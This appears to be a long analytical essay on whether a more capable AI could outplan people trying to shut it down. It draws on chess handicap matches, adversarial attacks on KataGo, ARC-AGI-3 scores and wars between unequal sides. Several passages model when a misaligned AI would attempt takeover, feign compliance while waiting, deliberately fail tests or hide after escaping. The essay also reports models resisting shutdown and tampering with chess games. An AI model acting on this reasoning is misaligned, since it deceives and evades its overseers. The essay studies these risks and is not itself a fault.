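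The same contributor also claims that a machine needs only a small advantage if it is consistent. The example is a game loosely based on the video game Dota 2, in which every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. The best players are about 12,000 points above average, or eight such steps, so their odds against an average player are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1.

A gap of 12,000 points is a large advantage, however. To see what a small one does, suppose two sides share 20 units of resources, and the loser of each round gives the winner one unit until one side has everything. The table shows the machine's chance of winning all 20 units if it wins half the rounds, and if it wins 55 in every 100.

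| Machine starts with | Chance if it wins 50% of rounds | Chance if it wins 55% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5% | 19% |
| 5 units | 25% | 64% |
| 10 units | 50% | 88% |

From the weakest start, the small advantage more than triples the machine's chance of winning, but the machine still loses about four times in five. It would do much better to acquire four more units before the contest began, which is the patient strategy Bostrom describes. The model leaves out everything the skeptics care about most, such as people noticing that they keep losing and refusing to play again.

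### From foreseeing to preventing

Russell's reply joins two steps, thinking of the shutdown and preventing it. A perfect tic-tac-toe player foresees every possible move and still cannot beat a careful opponent. A chess player can see checkmate coming two moves away and have no legal way to stop it. Foresight helps a planner only if it can do at least one of these things:

- block the move, for example by disabling the switch or running a copy elsewhere;
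- deter it, by making shutdown so costly that people hesitate;
- act before people do;
- avoid provoking it, by giving people no reason to act.

Blocking a shutdown requires access to the switch or to other computers. Deterrence requires control of something people value, and people must know about the threat, so a machine that relies on it can no longer pretend to be harmless. Acting first requires the machine to be ready before people become suspicious.

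The easiest way for a weak machine to avoid shutdown is to behave well, because that takes only patience. But it has to keep doing what its owners want, and meanwhile they benefit from its work and can improve their controls.

A planner can also make up for poor forecasts by reacting to each change as it comes, as a thermostat does. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared Kasparov to a thermostat. But reacting works only if the planner has enough power to counter the change, just as a thermostat can't keep a room warm on a very cold night if the heater is too weak.

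*The Power of Intelligence* concludes that there are limits to how well any mind could predict the behaviour of a human brain. A machine might know that people could cut its power, but not which technician would do it or on what day. It could prepare for every possibility, but each preparation takes resources and creates another chance for someone to notice.

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists open questions that the book does not settle, and perhaps cannot, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares give a strong argument for why a machine would try to keep itself running, but whether it could do so depends on its access and resources, which vary from one machine to another.

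### When a planner would take the risk

The earlier rule for when a machine would try to copy itself also shows when a foreseen switch would deter a takeover. Suppose the machine values continued compliance with its owners at *B*, a successful takeover at *V* and shutdown at zero. It attempts a takeover only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *B*/*V*.

With *B* at 20 and *V* at 100, the threshold for *p*, the chance of success, is 0.2. At 15 per cent, an attempt is worth 15 and compliance is worth 20, so the machine complies. At 30 per cent, an attempt is worth 30, so the machine makes it. *p* depends heavily on how quickly people detect an attempt and respond to it.

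Below the threshold, foresight protects people because the machine expects them to use the switch and holds back. A less perceptive machine would overrate its chances, make an attempt and probably fail.

The threshold is again higher for a machine that already gets most of what it wants. But if its preferences have almost nothing to do with human ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, *V* may be hundreds of times larger than *B*.

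Shutdown may also be worth something to the machine. Bostrom suggests that an AI might not mind being terminated if it expected its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who examined the failure would trust the next system more. If detection leaves the machine with value *D* instead of nothing, the threshold becomes (*B* − *D*)/(*V* − *D*).

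| Situation | *B* | *V* | *D* | Machine acts if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Machine gets most of what it wants under control | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Takeover is worth far more than compliance | 20 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Machine expects a successor with similar goals | 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.11 |

The rule compares acting now with complying permanently, but the machine can also wait. Suppose its chance of success is 0.15 today and it expects the chance to reach 0.5 in a year. Acting today is worth 15 and permanent compliance is worth 20, but complying for a year and then acting is worth 50, even ignoring what the machine gains during the year. Its owners would see the same year of perfect behaviour from a machine that meant no harm.

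Waiting is risky too, because people may replace or retrain the machine. Suppose its chance of success is 40 per cent now and will be 50 per cent in a year. If it is sure to be running then, it does better to wait. If there is a 30 per cent chance that people will replace it first, waiting gives it only a 35 per cent chance of success, so it does better to act now. Frequent replacement can therefore lead the machine to act earlier, when it is more likely to fail.

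Expecting replacement can also provoke attempts that would not otherwise happen, because the machine gains less from complying. If *B* falls from 20 to 10, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a machine that was complying at 0.15 now makes its attempt.

### Whether anything could refute the argument

A dangerous machine that is waiting for its chance to act would behave as well as a harmless one. Critics conclude that no observation could count against the claim that a better planner "will think of something". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and his coauthors, who say they have been told that their own work will destroy the world, call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent machines but none about earlier ones. They point out that a colleague who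 brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds the same pattern in an argument about God. Many philosophers take suffering that appears to serve no purpose as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that humans understand too little to conclude that the suffering has no purpose. Similarly, when people point to an AI's good behaviour in tests, Bostrom answers that the AI may be hiding its aims, and might even deliberately fail harder tests to seem less capable than it is.

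Danaher thinks this leads to one of two conclusions. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd, because by the same reasoning Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz, might already be biding its time. The other is that the idea is right and people should stop all AI research at once. He asks whether the debate has adopted an "absurdly low modal standard", in which people give great weight to outlandish scenarios merely because they are possible.

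One answer is that good behaviour is evidence of safety, but the better a machine can hide that it is dangerous, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose someone thinks a machine is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe machine passes every test. If a dangerous one would pass a given test only 20 per cent of the time, a single pass lowers the probability of danger from 50 to about 17 per cent. If a dangerous one would pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 49 per cent. There was no reason to think Watson could recognise a safety test, let alone fake one, so its good behaviour was informative. The same behaviour from a much better planner would be much weaker evidence of safety.

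People can also test the claim about planning before a catastrophe by setting a stronger planner against weaker ones in low-stakes contests, where the weaker side controls the off switch and the stronger side is free to look for a way around it. If the weaker side kept winning as the gap in planning ability grew, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Wins for the stronger side would support it, although a small contest cannot include everything people could do in a real one.

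Some predictions may be true even though they are hard to check. A forecaster can be sure that July will be warmer than January without knowing the temperature on any particular day. But that confidence comes from a long record of past Julys. There is no such record for the first conflict with a superhuman machine, so anyone equally confident about it needs some other support.

Barnett and colleagues expect evidence to accumulate in a middle stage, when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They argue that people would see problems and correct them during this stage. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections made while a machine is weak must keep working once it is strong, when a single failure would be fatal.

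The decision rule suggests that both could be partly right. In the middle stage, machines that misjudged their chances would act and fail, and people would learn from them, while machines that judged their chances well would stay quiet. Correcting the failures people can see would make machines safer if it removed the underlying aims, but might make them less safe if it mainly taught them not to get caught.

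Bostrom allows for a short interval, which he calls the conception of deception, before an AI realises that it needs to hide its plans, and people might catch it then. In tests, current models have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares see the harmful behaviour they cite as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues regard it as rare and humanlike. The origin of the motive matters little to people trying to shut a machine down, because one that imitates human self-preservation could resist as hard as one that reasoned that it should preserve itself.

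## Whether a change of rules removes the advantage of skill

Skeptics expect a planner's advantage to shrink when people change the terms of a contest, while their opponents expect the better planner to be better at the new contest too. Organisers can test this with games by changing one thing and counting who wins. People have taken pieces from the stronger side, altered the rules, looked for the stronger player's blind spots and set games whose rules the player has to work out.

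### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players have long evened up unequal games by removing a piece from the stronger side, which they call giving odds. Hoel imagined an extreme case, beating a superhuman machine that had only its king and pawns. A team separate from the main developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine, has adapted it to give odds to players on the website Lichess. By December 2025 the team's versions had played more than a million games.

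On 29 November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela, starting each game a rook ahead. For decades, people expected a master to win with that lead. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela ran on home computers, played up to twelve games at once and took a few seconds or less per move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents whose ratings averaged 2166.

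The five human winners did roughly what Hoel recommends and simplified the position until their extra material decided the game. They had to play almost perfectly, since nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, which uses Stockfish to judge each move, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela won by creating so many complications that the human eventually missed something, though a master with enough time can usually solve them.

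An extra rook helps a player far more when they have an hour to work out how to use it. In blitz games of about three minutes a side, the same version of Leela played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top fifty and still scored three points out of four. The odds team calculates that it performed at a rating of 2909 in those games and 2321 in the slower games in Jerusalem.

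In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, describes offering $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela took more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games, so he gave the players one more second per move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize after a losing first day. He said it had helped to play many even faster games against a version that started without its queen while he kept all his pieces.

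Another elite player, Hikaru Nakamura, drew a match of very fast games against Leela with an extra queen but lost with an extra rook and with an extra knight, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The table gives Leela's share of the points, counting a draw as half a point.

| Human's advantage | Time for the human | Opponent | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
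| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Xiong | 14 of 34 (41%) |

The odds team had to train Leela specially for handicap play. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes its unofficial match against Lenderman, which used the specialised network. Before that match, the best engine result at that speed and handicap was 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, by Komodo Dragon over three matches against grandmasters. Ordinary Stockfish does much worse with a large handicap. An amateur who put his own rating at about 1100 beat it in nine games out of ten when given an extra queen. Stockfish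 chooses moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, so once it is losing it has little basis for preferring a move that might fool a person.

Some of the skill carried over without special practice. The version that gave a queen for a knight had no network of its own, so it used one that a contributor had trained to play without a rook. It was still too strong for everyone except Xiong.

For slow games, the odds team estimates that an extra rook makes the match even for a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, and that an extra knight does so for a player rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster. By the usual Elo arithmetic, a player rated 2850 with an extra knight would score about 80 points out of 100. One slow match is consistent with these estimates. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, playing with an extra knight in January 2025, led 4 to 3 with one game left and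 so could no longer lose the match, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

Hoel is right, then, that enough material beats any amount of skill at chess. But the material needed depends on the speed of play and on how well the machine is prepared, and it has been growing. A knight handicap that a grandmaster could consider safe against Komodo Dragon would not have been safe against Leela.

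### Altering the rules of play

Chess960, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer devised, keeps the ordinary moves but shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements. This makes memorised openings almost useless. The odds team estimates that the change puts people at a greater disadvantage against machines, and that a human needs about 100 more rating points for an even match at Chess960 than at ordinary chess with the same handicap. People lose their opening knowledge too, and have to calculate from the first move against an opponent that calculates better. The estimate is the team's judgement, and a match would be stronger evidence.

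Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map, changes more often and more deeply than chess. Its publisher regularly alters the characters, their equipment and the map. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that had learned the game by playing against itself, beat the reigning world champions, OG. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI kept the system up to date during ten months of training. When the game or their own design changed, the engineers copied what the network had learned into a modified network that at first played the same way, then continued training it. They called this method surgery and used it more than twenty times.

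OpenAI later trained a new system from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original, OpenAI Five, and the new system beat the original in more than 98% of games. OpenAI could therefore adapt to a rule change by using more computing time between matches, but OpenAI Five could not have adapted this way during a match because it did not learn while it played.

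OpenAI had also narrowed the game to suit its system. The match against OG used 17 of the game's more than 100 characters and left out some equipment that lets a player control several units at once. If OG's players could have insisted on the full set of characters on the day, they would have had a much better chance, and OpenAI would have needed months more training to remove that advantage.

### A blind spot in Go

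The weaker side can also keep the rules and steer play into positions that the stronger side handles badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The most effective attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. The attacker could still win even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

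Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won convincingly against several superhuman Go programs, not only the one the attack had targeted. The ring is a weakness that people don't share, since a decent human player sees that the group is in danger.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence. Researchers trained their attacker further against KataGo's December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games. KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks in February 2024. The researchers then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move, sixteen times as many as before. Retraining seems to have made the attack harder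 and perhaps narrowed its forms, but a generally weak opponent still won more than half its games.

The attacks on KataGo are the best evidence from any game that a superhuman player can have a large weakness, and that the weakness can persist despite the owner's attempts to fix it. But the attackers could play against their own copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and KataGo did not learn during a match. People could do the same to a rogue AI only if they had a copy of it and it kept making the same mistake after seeing that mistake exploited.

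### Games whose rules the player must find out

Every machine described so far had practised under rules that its makers knew. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to measure how well a system copes without such practice. The player sees a small coloured grid and some actions, with no instructions. It has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. People can solve all the games. *Schema* (2026), which proposes a method for playing them, reports 25 public games and two further sets of 55 that the foundation has not released to the public.

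The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. In an example from the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the machine takes 100. The machine's efficiency is a tenth, and squaring it gives a score of 1%. Later levels count for more. If a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a machine that matches the human on level one, takes twice as many actions on level two and never finishes level three scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 6, or 25%.

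The squaring makes the play look worse than it was. A machine that finished everything but used 26% more actions than people would score only 63%.

When the ARC-AGI-3 test appeared, every leading model scored below 1%. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) puts the best result at 0.50%. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. At that point, the scores strongly supported the view that machines lose their advantage when the rules are unfamiliar.

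The support weakened quickly. The table separates two ways of running the test. The common set-up treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapter uses OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.50% | Common |
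| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Common |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Common |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Common |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's adapter |

The like-for-like score therefore rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules in its own shorthand.

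Memory accounts for much of the rest. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level in the common set-up, but Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The common set-up is fairer for comparing models, but a company that put an AI to work would give it the better memory, so the higher figure is closer to what people would face.

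Scores have since reached 100%. ARC Prize's results list shows GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% a week earlier. The list does not separate the two set-ups. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's adapter, so the November scores should not be read as a continuation of the 62.7%.

Other current models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% in November on the original ARC-AGI test, in which a model infers a pattern from a few examples and applies it once. It scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, being good at inferring rules from examples doesn't guarantee being good at finding them by trial and error.

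The leading models may not do as well with every unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Such training could teach a model how puzzle designers tend to think, even if it never saw a test game. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 roughly tied with two rivals instead of pulling ahead.

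In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one of the games when testers working with Duke University gave it software that people had built by hand for that game. With the same kind of help in an unfamiliar game, it scored 0%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Strategies that people write for a known game stop working when the game changes. The later models did far better because they could find new strategies themselves.

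### How long a change protects the weaker side

Changing the rules protected the weaker side for very different lengths of time. Unfamiliar rules defeated the best models for about half a year after ARC-AGI-3 came out. The ring attack on KataGo was still winning most of its games about a year and a half after its discovery. A large enough handicap at chess can protect a person indefinitely, if the person has time to think and the machine cannot win back the piece it gave up.

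The handicap is more reliable than surprise because it works even when the machine has full information about it, as Leela does. Surprise works only until the machine or the people who train it understand the change, which can happen before it matters. OpenAI Five's engineers, for example, adapted it to a new version of Dota 2 before it had to win a match that counted. People who mean to rely on an unexpected response therefore have reason to hold it back, although an untested response may also fail for reasons they didn't foresee. This trade-off is less of a problem for a response that removes something the machine needs.

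All these contests had organisers who enforced the new terms. Leela cannot give itself a rook before the game starts, and OpenAI Five could not refuse a new version of Dota 2. A machine outside a game could try to recover what people had taken from it and stop them from taking more. Models facing a lost chess game have sometimes tampered with the game, so an AI can change the rules too.

The tests also leave out things that would help people. Nobody in Jerusalem could add a second rook halfway through, bring in another engine or switch Leela off. Leela had played tens of thousands of games with a missing rook, whereas a machine facing its first real shutdown would have no such record to learn from. It might practise in simulations, but it would learn about a response only if the simulation included it. ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent. Its rules do not change while the player explores them, and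 its designers made sure that ordinary people could solve every game.

Average scores also don't show what happens after a single win, which matters much more in a conflict than in a match. Top grandmasters who had an extra rook in blitz won 9 of their 59 games, drew 11 and lost 39. If they played ten more independent games with the same odds, they would have about an 81% chance of winning at least once, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of not losing any.

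Whether the same handicap is enough could therefore depend on which side needs to succeed only once. People who could try again after each failure would need only an occasional success to switch off a machine that existed in one place. But if the machine needed to escape only once, people would have to stop every attempt, and a rule change that merely improved their odds would delay its escape by a few rounds.

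## What wars between unequal sides show

Several great powers have lost wars to much smaller opponents who refused to fight the kind of war the great power had prepared for. Skeptics can cite these wars as evidence that a weaker side can overcome an advantage by changing the terms. But political scientists measure strength by numbers of people and soldiers, not by planning ability, so they would count humanity as the strong side against a newly escaped AI.

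### Unequal stakes

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still lost. The United States later sent half a million and also withdrew. Mack (1975) tried to explain the change in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*.

Part of his answer is that nationalist forces stopped fighting on European terms. Many nineteenth-century armies had charged modern guns in the open and lost large numbers of men. Their successors hid in forests, in cities or among a friendly population. Hiding explains why they survived, but not why the great power left, since no guerrilla army could invade France or the United States.

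Mack attributes the withdrawals to a difference in how much the two sides had at stake. The insurgents were fighting an occupier in their own country, so for them the war was total. For the outside power it was limited, and the government had to weigh it against its other goals. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, the American force in Vietnam was less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population, and it was political limits that kept the government from sending more.

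Delay can make a side with limited stakes give up. If a government values victory at 100 and the war costs it 20 a year, it should leave once it expects the war to last more than five more years. The insurgents can therefore succeed without winning battles, by staying in the field and making a long war look certain. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger in 1969: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." But a government that valued victory at 10,000 would be willing to fight for 500 years at the same annual cost.

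Mack recognised this limit. He expected white settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa to fight harder than any distant colonial power, because they had nowhere else they wanted to go. The Soviet Union thought its own security was at stake in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and quickly crushed resistance in both.

In 1974 he also predicted that Portugal would withdraw from Africa and Britain from Northern Ireland, and he thought the only remaining question was when and how. Portugal left its African colonies within about a year. Britain continued its military operation in Northern Ireland until 2007, and the territory is still part of the United Kingdom. Unequal stakes create pressure to leave, but a government can resist it for decades.

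### Counting the wars

In 1974 Muhammad Ali beat George Foreman, the harder puncher, by leaning on the ropes and letting Foreman exhaust himself. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) uses the fight to introduce a theory that the result of an unequal war depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. Ali won within the rules of boxing, but a guerrilla army changes what counts as winning, from destroying the enemy's army to outlasting the enemy's patience.

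Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as unequal if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. The materially weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of the 197 such wars he lists between 1800 and 1998.

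He then sorted strategies into two approaches. A direct approach is meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as in an ordinary battle between armies, while an indirect approach is meant to destroy the enemy's will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars between opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69.

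The second percentage is based on only 22 wars. Arreguín-Toft's appendix lists these as the wars with opposite approaches, and the weaker side won 14 of them. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent. Even the low end is well above the 24 per cent of wars that weaker sides won when the approaches matched.

However, both sides used the same approach in about 36 of the 50 wars for which he records the strategies and in which the weaker side avoided defeat. One was the Russo-Japanese War, in which Japan beat a much larger empire at conventional warfare. A materially weaker side can win by planning and fighting better, so a machine with few resources could still defeat people if it plans better than they do.

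### How North Vietnam outlasted the United States

In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. Even after halving the American figure, Arreguín-Toft puts the ratio at 49 to 1. He divides the war into four contests, some of which went on at the same time.

| Contest | American method | Communist method | Who prevailed |
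|---|---|---|---|
| Air war over the North, 1965–68 | Bombing to break the North's will | Fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Manoeuvre and heavy firepower | Regular army units | United States |
| Guerrilla war in the South | Search-and-destroy missions | Ambush and evasion | The guerrillas |
| Guerrilla war in the South | Forced resettlement, and the Phoenix programme to kill guerrilla leaders | Ambush and evasion | United States |

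North Vietnam's leaders closely studied their defeats in the regular battles. Their soldiers learned to get so close to American troops that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men. The North also shifted more of its effort to the guerrilla war, which it could do quickly because it had forces trained for both kinds of fighting. The US Army had trained and equipped itself for a land battle in Europe.

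Guerrillas need somewhere their enemy cannot or will not follow. In Vietnam, forests and mountains hid the supply route that Americans called the Ho Chi Minh Trail. When the Phoenix programme destroyed many bases in the South, the survivors retreated into Cambodia.

The American victory in the Tet offensive of 1968 did not settle the war. The communist forces lost heavily, but the American government refused its generals' request for another 200,000 men, and President Johnson decided not to run again. Arreguín-Toft judges that by 1969 the United States had defeated the North's forces. The North then pulled some troops back across the border, fought less and waited for American voters to lose patience. American forces left in 1973, and the North took Saigon in 1975.

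Guerrillas leave their farms, towns and families within the enemy's reach, so guerrilla war depends on the enemy's restraint. In 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa were closely divided over whether to surrender, and their trust in British civility led them to fight on. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In the Caucasus, Russia struggled for decades against Muslim fighters who attacked from the beech forests of Chechnya and then hid in them. The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees and shelled the mountain strongholds with heavy artillery until resistance collapsed in 1859. A stronger side can destroy the guerrillas' hiding places if it accepts the losses and effort and doesn't intend to leave.

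### Disputes over the cause

Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue in *Rage Against the Machines* that governments have become worse at defeating insurgents because of the way armies are built. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, all of them wars in which the rebels fought as guerrillas. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards.

Before 1917, armies took most of their food and fodder from the people around them. Soldiers had to deal with villagers constantly, often brutally, and so learned who held power and who might inform. Armies built around tanks and trucks get their supplies from home and live on large bases. They have fewer foot soldiers to spare and find it harder to tell a guerrilla from a farmer, so they punish the wrong people and drive them to join the rebels.

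Lyall and Wilson compared states that had more than 834 soldiers for each armoured vehicle with states that had 108 or fewer. With other factors held constant, the second group's expected chance of victory was 50 per cent lower, though the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 7 to 89 per cent. Outside help had a larger effect, cutting the state's chance of winning by 87 per cent when the rebels received both material aid and refuge in a neighbouring country. High ground made no clear difference, which suggests that refuge across a border protects rebels better than mountains do, although altitude is a poor measure of forests and cities.

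They also criticise Arreguín-Toft's study. It mixes guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, its cut-off for counting a war as unequal seems arbitrary to them, and its main comparison does not separate the effect of strategy from that of terrain or type of government. Strategy may also depend on circumstances. If rebels choose guerrilla war mainly when they have a refuge and a half-hearted opponent, the refuge and the opponent may explain much of their success.

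His coding raises other doubts. He counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the Korean War counts as a success for the weaker side. He writes in a footnote that he coded Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but the appendix lists it as a same-approach war. Moving it would barely change the result, from 14 wins in 22 to 15 in 23. More importantly, the appendix also lists the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet failure in Afghanistan, which are among the best-known guerrilla successes of the century, as same-approach wars, where his theory predicts that the stronger side will win. The theory fits Algeria only with the added claim that French torture won the Battle of Algiers and then turned opinion in France against the war.

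Who counts as the winner can also depend on when the outcome is judged. The description of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* presents the American war in Afghanistan as won in a few months, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

More than one list of wars shows governments succeeding less often. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, looked only at foreign powers fighting insurgents and found that these powers won militarily in 72 per cent of cases before 1946 and 48 per cent afterwards. The reason for the decline is less settled. Mack thought that any government would face divisions over a long limited war, though an open political system might make them worse. Zhukov, using almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, found that democracies were more likely to succeed, while Lyall and Wilson found that after 1945 states did worse the more democratic they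 were. None of these studies gives much reason to doubt that a refuge helps insurgents, and in all of them the great powers still win often.

### An exercise that restarted after the wrong side won

In the summer of 2002 the American military ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined real troops with computer simulation and cost about $250 million. The Blue team played the United States and used new methods that relied on superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red team, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

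Van Riper assumed that Blue would listen to anything he sent electronically, so he used motorcycle couriers and signalled to aircraft with lights. When Blue's fleet arrived and demanded that he surrender, he struck first. He launched more missiles at once than the fleet's simulated defences could handle and sent small boats to attack. Within minutes Red had sunk more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

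The organisers put the ships back in the water and carried on. They then made Van Riper expose air-defence equipment so that Blue could destroy it, and barred him from firing on aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. He gave up command of Red when he found that the organisers were overruling his orders, and Blue went on to win.

The organisers restarted the exercise because thousands of troops were waiting to practise landings and test equipment, and they would have learned nothing if it had ended in its first days. Defenders of the exercise have also argued that the simulation made Red's attack easier than a real one would have been. But because the organisers then forbade Red's best moves, Blue's eventual victory was poor evidence that its new methods would work against an enemy free to make those moves.

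Tests of AI systems can go wrong in the same way. If testers rule out every move they consider unfair, they learn how the system performs under their rules but little about what it would do in a real conflict, where those rules don't apply and losses can't be reversed.

Van Riper's success supports both sides of the argument about AI. The couriers show that people can use older methods to get around an opponent who depends on electronic surveillance. But Red had fewer resources than Blue and won by foreseeing Blue's plan and moving first, which is how Bostrom and Russell fear a machine would win.

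### Who would be the guerrilla

In the first weeks after an escape, a rogue AI would resemble the guerrillas more than people would. It could hide among the millions of ordinary programs on other people's computers. People would have the army's problem of telling it apart from those programs without wrecking the systems they rely on. A government that gave it computers its pursuers couldn't reach would provide the kind of refuge that did the most damage to the states in Lyall and Wilson's data.

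People would be in the guerrillas' position only later, if a machine already controlled much of what they depended on. They would then share some of the insurgents' advantages, since they would be numerous, know their surroundings and have their survival at stake. But Mack warns that an outside threat unites people only if they believe that it endangers everyone and that resisting is better than surrendering. In occupied Europe, most people did not believe this until the war turned against Germany. A machine that kept the power on and the shops stocked might face little resistance.

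People resisting a more capable AI would have more trouble finding a refuge than the Vietnamese did. Couriers and paper would keep some plans private, but guerrillas live off villages that can feed them, while a modern city depends on electricity, payments and deliveries that the AI might control. An AI with access to phones and cameras would not have the shortage of information that hampers mechanised armies, as long as people kept using those devices. It would still need robots or obedient people to act on that information. Guerrillas also rely on their enemy's restraint, and the AI's need for human workers might impose some until robots could replace them.

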